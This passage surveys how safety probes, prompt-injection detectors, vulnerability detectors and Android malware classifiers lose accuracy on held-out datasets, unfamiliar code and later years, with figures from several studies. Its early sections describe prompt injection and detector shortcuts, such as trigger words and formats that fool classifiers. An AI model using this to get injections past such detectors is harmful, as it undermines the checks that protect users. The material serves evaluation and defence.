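Training sets for safety classifiers often take harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from an unrelated one, so the two groups differ in many ways besides harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. When training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, accuracy was above 98%. But a probe on Llama-3.1-70B that was trained on one set of harmful questions recognised only 0.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, as harmful.

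To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes correctly left 83% to 100% of them unflagged in the combinations tested. The first test is severe, because its prompts differ by only a few words from prompts in the harmful dataset used for training, but the results are still good evidence that these probes relied more on phrasing than on content.

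### Held-out-dataset tests

Pooling many datasets should make any single difference less useful as a shortcut. Fomin (2026) tested this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails, tool results or other text that a model reads.

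The main classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Fomin first used fivefold cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. This gave an AUROC of 0.996. A *held-out-dataset test* instead trains without one whole dataset and tests on it. Repeating this for every dataset gave a pooled AUROC of 0.912. Across four language models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

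Six datasets have official test sets, which allow a direct comparison of accuracy, although the two columns below use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Other prompts from it in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
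| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The false positive rate on the Enron emails, all of which are harmless, rises from 0.8% to 17.4%. The higher rate is the relevant one for someone who wants to screen a company's email, unless the training data already includes similar email.

Part of the gap may come from differences in thresholds between datasets. The pooled AUROC compares scores from 17 separately trained probes (Fomin merged two similar datasets), so it falls if their scores are on different scales. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of calibration in prompt-injection detectors, mentions another evaluation that tests on held-out datasets to check whether thresholds transfer. But thresholds can't explain the whole gap, because AUROC within a single mixed dataset was as low as 0.655.

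### Why single-class datasets invite shortcuts

In Fomin's collection, six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Any cue that identifies one of these datasets, such as an email header or a standard opening sentence, also gives the label. Such cues are easy to find. A classifier trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. With the raw activations that the main probe uses, accuracy was 89.1%.

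The dataset sizes and class shares that Fomin lists show how much a classifier could gain from recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A program that used only this information, and always gave the dataset's more common label, would be right for 90% of the prompts. If it used each dataset's malicious share as the score, its AUROC would be 0.97. Cross-validation would therefore rank this program well above the real probe's held-out result of 0.912, although it uses no information about attacks. It would have no basis for classifying prompts from a held-out dataset.

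The accuracy gap persists on mixed datasets, averaging 12.5 points across five of them. Fomin left out a sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are malicious, and including it would raise the gap to 41.1 points. Its exclusion is somewhat arbitrary, since one of the remaining five is 91% malicious.

### Are the shortcuts responsible for the gap?

Fomin looked for shortcuts among the 50 autoencoder features with the largest weights. If w is a feature's weight in the full classifier and w₋ᵢ its weight when dataset i is held out, its retention is

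r = minᵢ (w₋ᵢ / w)

A feature with a retention below 0.5 counts as a shortcut, because at least half its weight depends on a single dataset. By this rule, 28% of the top features for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B were shortcuts. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it is 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

A feature can have low retention and still be relevant to harm. Mosscap accounts for six of Llama's 14 shortcuts, and it is the only source of password-extraction attacks. A feature that recognised requests for a secret password would lose weight without Mosscap, even though it detects a real attack. But all the Mosscap prompts share a system prompt, which would make an ideal shortcut, and retention can't distinguish a feature that detects the attack from one that detects the system prompt.

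Removing the 14 features and retraining lowered the average AUROC on mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carry much the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. Holding out a dataset also removes useful information about some attacks from training, so at least part of the gap probably reflects unfamiliar attacks. When Fomin held out both datasets of direct harmful requests together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

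Seven standard remedies did little for the held-out results:

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a classifier that names the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
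| Balancing the classes | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Removing 22 shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

The failure of reweighting is unsurprising. These weights don't describe any target population, so they are not importance weights, and weighting an all-malicious dataset more heavily doesn't add benign examples to it. Fomin acknowledges that the tuning was limited, so better settings may exist.

Removing the directions that identify datasets from the activations raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset of injected emails but lowered it by 34 points on a dataset of injected tool results. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that indicate harm. When each dataset contains only one class, some conflict between removing dataset differences and detecting harm is unavoidable. If an all-malicious dataset and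 an all-harmless one had identically distributed features, the two error rates would add up to at least 100%, by the base-rate limit from the previous section.

### The form of the training examples

Fomin trained new probes, but existing downloadable detectors depend on their training data in a similar way. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors, setting each detector's threshold separately for each test to give a 1% false positive rate. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, tables and answers about code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where AI agents use tools. The detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated.

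PIGuard's training data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though none of the attacks used in the test. It also includes 53 of the 62 attacks in a third collection, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the product names that a shopping tool returns. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those with unfamiliar ones. With only nine unfamiliar attacks, the difference means little, but familiarity gave no large advantage. Liu's search for exact copies found no overlap between the attacks in the two agent benchmarks and the training data of the detector that did best on both. That detector had been trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results, so its training examples matched the form of the benchmark attacks.

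### A change of subject and a change of format

Shire and Kim (2026) tested these two changes separately in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained three prompt-injection detectors on the same data: a linear classifier that uses words and word pairs, and two fine-tuned language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. All three had an F1 above 96 on ordinary test prompts.

The harmless texts for the change of subject came from medical, legal, financial and programming sources, and GPT-4o-mini wrote injections in each field's vocabulary.

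| Subject | DistilBERT recall | DistilBERT false positives | Linear recall | Linear false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 100% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT misses more than half the attacks about code, while both detectors flag a quarter of the harmless legal texts. Averaging over subjects would hide that the errors on code let attacks through, while those on legal texts block legitimate users. DistilBERT's figure for legal texts is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 20 points over five training runs.

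To change the format, Shire and Kim wrapped prompts in JSON (a common data format), surrounded them with other text, or added an opening that resembled a system prompt. In this test the main problem was false positives, with the three detectors flagging 78% to 81% of harmless prompts. These prompts were already difficult because they discuss security or AI instructions. The detectors flagged 38% to 47% of them in their original format, so the new formats roughly doubled the rate. DeBERTa's false positive rate was highest with the added opening, at 92%. That change is also the most likely to alter what a prompt means, and nobody independently checked that the labels still applied.

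The linear classifier's weights show some of its shortcuts. Words such as "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" strongly raise the predicted probability of an injection, but they also occur in ordinary questions about security. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks got an injection probability of 0.85. Shire and Kim suspect that the two language models rely on similar cues, but they didn't examine the models' internal features.

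Shire and Kim tried to break the association between security vocabulary and harmful prompts by adding 419 harmless prompts containing such vocabulary to the training data. DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar, specially written test prompts, but barely changed on security-related prompts from public collections, going from 31.4% to 31.0%. DeBERTa had apparently learned to recognise the style of the added prompts instead of learning that security vocabulary can be harmless. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no clear difference to the false positive rate on the public prompts. Shire and Kim didn't test whether adding prompts from the public collections would have worked better.

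## How well do vulnerability detectors work on unfamiliar code?

The datasets used to train vulnerability detectors contain shortcuts too. Risse and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone. It had an F1 of 86 on BigVul, where the best published detector had 96, and 62 on Devign, where the best had 68. Word counts can't show whether a function checks a value before or after using it, so a high score on these datasets is weak evidence that a detector recognises vulnerabilities. On DiverseVul the classifier scored only 11, compared with 48 for the best detector, so that dataset may contain fewer shortcuts.

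If a detector does well on such a benchmark and badly elsewhere, the unfamiliar code may therefore be the reason, but the benchmark score may also have been too high.

### Shift or a flawed benchmark?

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) introduced a more realistic dataset, ReVeal, with functions from the Chromium browser and the Debian Linux kernel. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) summarise the 2020 paper's main result as a drop in performance of more than 50%, due to flawed training data and overly simple models. Because the drop had several causes, we can't tell from it how much was due to unfamiliar code.

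*DiverseVul* (2023) isolates the effect of new projects better. It merged its own dataset with five older ones, for a total of about 524,000 functions from 933 projects, and trained eleven kinds of detector. One test split the functions at random, and the other kept 95 whole projects out of training. None of the eleven had an F1 above 12 on the unseen projects. The table shows the results for CodeT5 Small, a language model pretrained on code.

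| | Random split | Unseen projects | Unseen projects, class weights in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 42.2% | 7.2% | 17.5% |
| False positive rate | 3.9% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Precision | 48.4% | 13.4% | 17.0% |
| F1 | 45.1 | 9.4 | 17.2 |

A lower base rate explains only part of the drop in F1. The figures imply that about 7.9% of functions were vulnerable in the random test set and 3.7% in the unseen projects. If recall and the false positive rate had stayed the same, F1 would have dropped to about 35, not 9. The detector also got worse at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones, beyond any increase in caution. When vulnerable functions were given more weight in training, the false positive rate on unseen projects was close to its level in the random split, but recall was still less than half as high.

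However, the random split is too easy. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that 3.3% of the vulnerable test functions in DiverseVul were identical to training functions except for spacing. They also note that a single commit (a recorded change to the code) often fixes the same mistake in several functions, which a random split spreads across the training and test sets. Some of the gap between the two tests therefore comes from near-copies in the random one. About 40% of the "vulnerable" labels in DiverseVul are wrong, but this is a less likely explanation for the gap because wrong labels should lower the scores in both tests.

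Ding and colleagues tried to remove these flaws in a new dataset, PrimeVul. They merged four older datasets and deleted all duplicates. They kept a "vulnerable" label only if the security commit changed no other function, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to that function. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were right. They trained the detectors on the oldest 80% of the functions and tested them on the newest 10%. The table shows F1 for three of the detectors.

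| Detector | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 62.9 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| UnixCoder | 65.5 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| StarCoder2 | 68.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |

StarCoder2 loses 65 points between the first two columns. Training on PrimeVul removes the mismatch between the datasets but recovers only 15 of those points, so most of the loss has other causes. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions also occur in the training set, and an earlier manual check found that only a quarter of the "vulnerable" labels were correct. PrimeVul also has a lower base rate, 2.7% in its test set, which reduces F1 further. The 15 points partly reflect BigVul's wrong labels as well as shift, because a detector trained on BigVul has learned from those labels. However, the last column still includes some shift, since the test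 functions are newer than the training functions.

Even on BigVul, the detectors were weaker than their F1 scores suggested. With the threshold set to allow a false positive rate of at most 0.5%, CodeBERT missed 82% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul and 89% of those in PrimeVul.

### Distance from the training data

The test by Ievtushenko and colleagues avoids several of these problems. It uses 8,065 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, covering seven classes of memory and resource errors. The base rate is 50% in every test group. Each project supplies equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions, so a detector gains nothing from recognising the project. The researchers cut functions longer than 1,500 characters down to the changed lines and up to eight lines around them. This makes the task easier than real use, where nobody knows in advance which lines matter.

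They set aside 845 pairs for testing, in five groups:

| Test group | Pairs | Mean distance from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 238 | about 0.49 |
| Familiar repair patterns | 160 | about 0.49 |
| New repair patterns | 178 | about 0.65 |
| New projects | 148 | about 0.65 |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 | 121 | 0.705 |

A repair pattern here is a cluster of patches whose changed lines look alike. To measure the distance of a function x from the training data, the researchers

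1. ran it through the pretrained CodeBERT and took the embedding from the third of its twelve layers;
2. "whitened" the embedding, which means shifting and rescaling the numbers so that, over the training data, they are uncorrelated and all vary equally;
3. found the training function with the most similar embedding and subtracted the similarity from 1.

If z(x) is the whitened embedding and the xᵢ are the training functions, the distance is

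d(x) = 1 − maxᵢ cos(z(x), z(xᵢ))

Without whitening, a few directions that mostly reflect common syntax would dominate the similarity between raw embeddings. The score separated the three unfamiliar groups from the familiar ones with an average AUROC of 0.739. Averaging over the 100 nearest functions instead of using only the nearest one reduced this to 0.598, so a function seems to count as familiar if it resembles even one training example. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the layer and the number of neighbours using results from the same test groups.

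They then fine-tuned CodeBERT both to classify functions and to give functions with the same label similar embeddings. The detector's overall accuracy was 61.4%. They sorted the test functions into ten equal groups by distance in its embeddings. Accuracy was 83.4% in the nearest group and 47.9% in the farthest, while the share of repaired functions it flagged rose from 16.7% to 63.1%. Distance was much less useful for predicting individual errors, with an AUROC of 0.593.

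A tool could use the distance to abstain on unfamiliar code. Accuracy was 71.6% on the nearest 30% of functions and 53.4% on the farthest 40%. These figures and the overall accuracy imply about 62% for the 30% in between. A tool that abstained only on the farthest 40% would be right about 67% of the time on the rest, five or six points above the overall accuracy. To reach 71.6%, it would have to abstain on 70% of the functions, and it would still flag a third of the repaired functions it judged.

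Much of the gain also comes from the nearest tenth, where the figure was 83.4%, compared with an average of about 66% in the second and third tenths. The researchers removed exact copies, but some functions in the nearest tenth may be close variants of training functions, which a detector can classify from memory.

The same kind of distance also predicted the accuracy of another detector, based on the larger language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Its accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest tenth to 53.9% in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%.

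### New projects and later code

Distance from the training data does not fully explain which shifts are harmful. The functions from 2024 were the farthest away, but the detector was right on 57.4% of them, compared with 51.7% for new projects. This may be partly because the researchers set aside whole projects before taking the 2024 vulnerabilities from what remained, so the 2024 code could still come from projects in the training data. The difference is also uncertain, with a standard error of about three points because there are so few pairs.

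The detector tested by Ievtushenko and colleagues missed a similar share of vulnerable functions in later code and in new projects. It missed 45.5% of those from 2024, and its accuracy and false positive rate on new projects imply that it missed 46% there. It raised more false alarms on new projects, where it flagged 51% of repaired functions, compared with about 40% in later code. These results support the researchers' view that false alarms are the main problem on new projects, but not their view that missed vulnerabilities are the main problem on later code.

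The embeddings offer a partial explanation. New projects were the only group whose repaired functions were closer, on average, to the centre of the vulnerable training functions than to the centre of the repaired ones. Across all groups, the share of repaired functions that the detector flagged rose from 9.4% to 58.8% with their closeness to vulnerable training functions. Some rise is expected, because the detector classifies functions using these embeddings. This doesn't explain why repaired functions from new projects are closer to the vulnerable ones, but unfamiliar macros and naming habits are plausible reasons.

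### Pairs that get the same verdict twice

The detector got both members of a pair right in 39.5% of familiar pairs, 22.5% of pairs with new repair patterns, 19.8% of later pairs and 18.9% of pairs from new projects. Guessing independently on each function would get both right 25% of the time. Because the last three scores are below 25%, Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that detectors systematically misjudge repairs in unfamiliar code.

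This doesn't follow. A detector that flags every function is right on half of them but gets no pair right. To show a systematic error, one would have to find more pairs with both verdicts wrong than pairs with both right. The accuracy reveals whether this is so, because a pair with the same verdict twice always contains one correct verdict and one error:

share of pairs right − share of pairs reversed = 2 × accuracy − 1

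The published percentages are enough to recover the counts:

| | New projects | Later code |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 28 | 24 |
| Same verdict twice | 97 | 91 |
| Reversed | 23 | 6 |
| Share right when the verdicts differ | 55% | 80% |

In both groups, the detector gave both versions the same verdict in most pairs, and reversed pairs did not outnumber correct ones. The groups have similar scores, 18.9% and 19.8%, but the table shows a difference in the pairs where the detector did distinguish the two versions. It was usually right about which version of a later function was vulnerable, but did little better than chance on new projects.

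### Tests on vulnerabilities from 2025

Lu and Lagaisse tested two trained detectors on vulnerabilities that became public after the training data was collected. ReVeal, which shares its name with the dataset, represents a function as a graph, and LineVul is a fine-tuned CodeBERT. They first trained and tested both detectors on four older datasets. The table shows F1 for LineVul. The last column gives the approximate F1 of a program that flags everything, which depends only on the base rate.

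| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on Juliet | Trained on BigVul | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 94.5 | 94.5 | 0 | 54 |
| Devign | 60.1 | 54.0 | 1.9 | 63 |
| BigVul | 91.0 | 10.7 | 91.0 | 11 |
| ICVul | 51.7 | 51.2 | 13.1 | 58 |

The detector trained on Juliet, the artificial test suite, does worse than a program that flags everything when tested on Devign and on ICVul, a dataset built from security patches, even though it seems to transfer moderately well to both. Detectors trained on Devign or ICVul and tested on the same dataset also do worse than that program, so the rows for these two datasets can't show a loss from shift.

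For the new test, Lu and Lagaisse collected 100 vulnerabilities from Linux and 100 from Chromium, all disclosed since May 2025. The dataset has 13,326 functions, including 263 vulnerable ones paired with their repaired versions. Flagging every function would give an F1 of 3.9, and the eight trained detectors scored between 3.5 and 8.7. When trained on Devign, LineVul found every vulnerability, but only by flagging almost every function. None of the eight got more than 5.4% of the pairs right.

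When trained on BigVul, LineVul detected 76% of the Chromium vulnerabilities and none of the Linux ones. When trained on ICVul, it detected 50% of the Chromium ones and 96% of the Linux ones. The detectors probably respond partly to which project the code comes from, since a difference in difficulty between the two projects' vulnerabilities wouldn't easily explain this reversal.

Four language models with 16 to 32 billion parameters, used without special training, did no better. The best result came from Mistral-Small-24B with a few solved examples in the prompt, which had an F1 of 5.4 and got 5.8% of the pairs right. However, Lu and Lagaisse required the models to reply with only a label in a fixed format, limited replies to 384 tokens and switched off the reasoning mode of the one model that had it. The models could not write out their analysis even when the prompt asked for it step by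 step. The test is therefore weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

### Frontier models in 2026

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, allowed much longer answers, up to 32,768 tokens for most models. They tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, asking about each function three times and taking the majority verdict. The table shows four of the models.

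| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both passed | Reversed | Right when the verdicts differ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 87% | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 65% | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 90% | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 85% | 67.2 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 but the lowest share of pairs with both functions classified correctly. It flags nearly every function as vulnerable, and because half the functions are vulnerable, flagging every one would give an F1 of 66.7. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both functions in a pair (0.86) and hardly at all with how often it classified both correctly (0.16).

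Cichoń and Dmitruk compare each model with a program that flags every function with the same probability p. This program gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses equally many. They therefore score each model by subtracting the share of pairs it reverses from the share it gets right, which gives such a program a score of zero. For 37 of the 68 models, the score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 15.8 points and Qwen3-8B scored 9.5, although Qwen3-8B got more pairs right.

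The larger models seldom gave different verdicts on the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function, but when they did, they were right about 85% to 90% of the time. These models can evidently recognise some repairs. For 64 of the 68 models, the two verdicts agreed more often than they would if the model judged each function independently, so the verdict depends heavily on the code that both versions share.

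Unfamiliar code probably doesn't explain these low scores, because most of the pairs were public before the models came out and the models may well have seen them in training. Newer models may do better, and Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) also found that six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged too much, with false positive rates of 10% to 50% on single functions in C, Java and Python. They also report the discovery of more than 100 previously unknown vulnerabilities in public repositories, so poor verdicts on isolated functions don't mean that AI systems can't find vulnerabilities in whole programs.

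### Missing context

Risse and colleagues found that context from outside the function mattered for every vulnerable function they confirmed. In roughly half the cases, that context involved other functions that the vulnerable one called. In 40% to 47% it involved the arguments that callers could pass, and in most of the rest it involved global settings or type definitions. For example, a function in JasPer, an image library, can write past the end of a buffer, but the compiler includes the dangerous line only if a certain setting is absent, so the same code can be vulnerable in one build and safe in another.

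This leads to the concept shift described in the first section. Let x be the text of the function and c its context. Then

P(vulnerable | x) = Σ P(vulnerable | x, c) P(c | x)

where the sum runs over all possible contexts. The first factor is the same everywhere, because a given function in a given context is either vulnerable or not. The second depends on the habits of a project's programmers.

Suppose many functions divide by a parameter without checking it. In the source projects, 10% of these functions have a caller that can pass zero, and in the target project 60% do. If the detector is given only the function, the best rule it can learn from the source projects is to label all such functions safe. That rule is wrong for 10% of them in the source projects and 60% in the target. Neither more source data nor importance weights based on the function's text would help, because the text is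 the same in both.

The results for different kinds of error fit this explanation. Ievtushenko and colleagues' detector was right on 72.2% of the functions with out-of-bounds writes, where the relevant code is often close together. It was right on only 54.2% of those with use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released, perhaps in another function. The two classes were nearly the same distance from the training data, and the use-after-free class had 1,636 training examples.

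But missing context can't fully explain the results of the paired tests, because the two versions of a function usually have much the same context. A detector should often be able to tell which version is safer without seeing that context. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained linear probes on the internal activations of 67 models to do this. On pairs of nearly equal length, the median probe ranked the vulnerable version higher 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. The probes may have learned only that repairs tend to add code, since the median fell to 55% on pairs where the repair had removed some. Still, the activations contain information about the repair that the models' verdicts mostly don't reflect.

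Risse and colleagues consider letting detectors abstain when the context is missing, but by their figures this would leave almost no vulnerabilities to find. They also suggest giving the detector the whole repository, or asking it to produce a test that triggers the flaw. If c becomes part of the input, the concept shift in the example becomes covariate shift. Overlap is then harder to achieve, because two projects are even less likely to share a function and all its callers than the function alone.

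Some evidence suggests that describing the context can help. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a system by Wang and Huang in which several AI agents first write a contract for the code, stating how it should behave, and then look for violations. The system got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right, while the seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested on a sample from the same dataset got 7% to 18%. The system also differs from a single prompted model in other ways, so the contract may not account for the whole gain.

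## How do code detectors fare as malware changes and machines write more code?

The tests of vulnerability detectors on later code cover only a short period. Malware collections go back much further, because antivirus services record when a program first appeared and label millions of programs. These collections are therefore the best evidence of how code detectors' performance changes over time.

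Most malware belongs to families, groups of programs that share much of their code. If researchers collect programs over several years and split them at random into training and test sets, the training set will contain members of nearly every family, including those that first appeared in the final year. The detector can then identify a test program by its similarity to training programs from the same family. In use, it would have to classify the first members of a new family without having been trained on any others.

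Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect of this on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. In each test period, the malware and the benign apps come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can succeed by recognising the date, for example from a system function that didn't exist when the malware was written.
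3. The test set contains as much malware as the detector would meet in use. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and they settled on 10%.

The table shows F1 scores for two detectors on data that is always 10% malware. DREBIN is a linear classifier that looks for permissions, system calls and network addresses, and MaMaDroid models how an app's functions call one another.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
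|---|---|---|
| Random split | 91 | 83 |
| Training on newer apps, testing on older ones | 76 | 49 |
| Malware in time order, benign apps from other dates | 77 | 65 |
| Both classes in time order | 58 | 32 |

Breaking only the second rule raises MaMaDroid's score from 32 to 65. The third rule matters even more. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing are malware, MaMaDroid scores 96 in time order, but a program that flagged every app would score 94.7.

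Pendlebury and colleagues also tested detectors trained with 10% malware on data with 90% malware. At that proportion, precision is close to 100%, so F1 depends almost entirely on recall. These scores imply that DREBIN decayed almost entirely by missing more malware, with recall falling from about 89% on a random split to about 45% on a time-ordered split while its false positive rate stayed near 1%.

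To compare detectors over time, they proposed the area under time, or AUT. For N monthly scores, it is

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ ½ [F1(k) + F1(k + 1)]

where k runs from 1 to N − 1. Over 24 months, AUT was 58 for DREBIN, 32 for MaMaDroid and 64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features. The scores in the original publications would have put MaMaDroid first. Because AUT is an average, it can hide when a detector fails. DREBIN was better than the neural network for the first few months, so it would have been the better choice for anyone who retrains often.

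### When two datasets follow the same rules

These rules are not enough to make results consistent across datasets. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, compared two Android datasets that cover the same years and follow all three rules. DREBIN's AUT, averaged over one-year tests, was 86 on one dataset and 70 on the other.

One likely reason is where the apps came from. In the dataset with the higher scores, nearly all benign apps came from Google Play and 82% of the malware came from VirusShare, a malware archive. To test whether detectors can use an app's origin as a shortcut, the researchers collected new apps from Google Play and from other app stores. The table gives F1 for DREBIN and HCC, a newer detector. Every test set is 10% malware, so a detector that flagged every app would score 18.

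| Training apps | Test apps | DREBIN | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| Google Play | Other stores | 26.5 | 26.1 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from other stores | Same arrangement | 89.9 | 93.6 |
| Benign from Google Play, malware from other stores | Stores swapped | 8.2 | 7.6 |

The detectors score highest when an app's label can be predicted from its store, and they do worse than flagging every app when the stores are swapped. Even without this shortcut, scores fall by about 50 points when the detectors are tested on apps from other stores. That drop is larger than DREBIN's drop over time in the table from *TESSERACT*, although the two experiments used different apps.

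Dates can mislead too, because many studies order apps by a creation date stored in the file, which may be wrong or much earlier than the app's release. When Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues ordered one dataset by creation date, all five of their detectors seemed stable through 2017. Ordering the same apps by the date an archive collected them revealed a clear decay in performance. Windows studies have a similar difficulty. *EXE-Bench* (2026) relies on the timestamps inside its test programs because only 33% of the programs appear on VirusTotal, an antivirus scanning service that records when it first received each file.

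The choice of years can reverse the ranking of two detectors. On one dataset, DREBIN had an AUT of 79 when trained on 2016 and tested on 2017, while a neural network with the same features had 52. One year later, DREBIN scored 64 and the neural network scored 82. Results from a single pair of training and test years are therefore weak evidence that one detector ages better than another.

### Twelve years of Android apps

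Two newer datasets cover 2013 to 2025, except for 2015. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million apps for *LAMDA* and trained detectors on those from 2013 and 2014. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used 858,859 apps for *McNdroid* and trained only on those from 2013. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, using features extracted without running the app. The first column of results comes from held-out months of 2013 and 2014 in *LAMDA* and from 2014 in *McNdroid*.

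| | Close to training | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LAMDA*, F1 | 97.5 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| *LAMDA*, malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| *LAMDA*, false positive rate | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| *LAMDA*, AUROC | 0.996 | 0.741 | 0.780 |
| *McNdroid*, F1 | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| *McNdroid*, AUROC | 0.984 | 0.823 | 0.840 |

As in the older tests, almost all of the loss comes from missed malware. The loss doesn't grow steadily with time. In *LAMDA*, F1 recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022 and fell again from 2023 to 2024, and results within each period varied by more than 20 points. The two datasets are not independent evidence, since the same university group built both from the same archive.

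The detector in *LAMDA* missed more malware in 2018–2025 than in 2016–2017, but it raised fewer false alarms and its AUROC was no lower. Its scores had apparently drifted downwards, so part of the later loss in performance comes from a threshold that had become too strict.

About 37% of the apps in *LAMDA* are malware, which breaks the third rule. If 10% were malware and the error rates stayed as in the table, F1 would start at about 88 instead of 97.5 and end at about 49. The unrealistic share inflates the starting score more than the final one. All these datasets also leave out apps that only one, two or three antivirus products flag, which makes the labels more reliable, but a detector in use has to judge those apps too.

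Kamol and colleagues tried adding records of each app's behaviour when it runs and a graph of its function calls. For LightGBM, the best combination raised F1 in 2018–2025 from 35.7 to 47.9 but lowered AUROC to 0.791, so the gain may come from where the threshold fell rather than from better ranking. Retraining helped F1 more. With a method that picks 400 apps a month for labelling, F1 was 87.0 in 2016–2017 and 70.5 in 2018–2025, compared with 95.9 at the start.

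The results for Windows look much better but cover a much shorter time. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) trained LightGBM on a year of files, most of them Windows programs, and tested it on files from the next twelve weeks. The classifier caught 94.5% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) also describes drift as less pronounced for Windows programs and PDF files than for Android apps.

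### New malware, new benign programs or a new base rate?

The losses in *TESSERACT* and *LAMDA* must come from changes within the classes, not from changes in the share of malware. Pendlebury and colleagues kept that share close to 10% throughout *TESSERACT*, so it can't explain the decay there. It can't explain the missed malware in *LAMDA* either, because changing only the share of malware leaves recall unchanged.

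Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, separated the effect of benign apps from that of malware, using Android apps from 2014 to 2018. For each test month, they compared three versions of a linear classifier:

- one trained only on the first six months;
- one that also trained on malware and benign apps from half of the test month;
- one that also trained on the malware from that half, but not on its benign apps.

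All three then classified the other half of the month's apps. The last two performed almost equally well, so information about the new benign apps helped little. Most of the malware that the better-informed classifier caught and the original one missed belonged to two families, Airpush and Dnotua. Adding later Dnotua samples to the original training data improved detection considerably.

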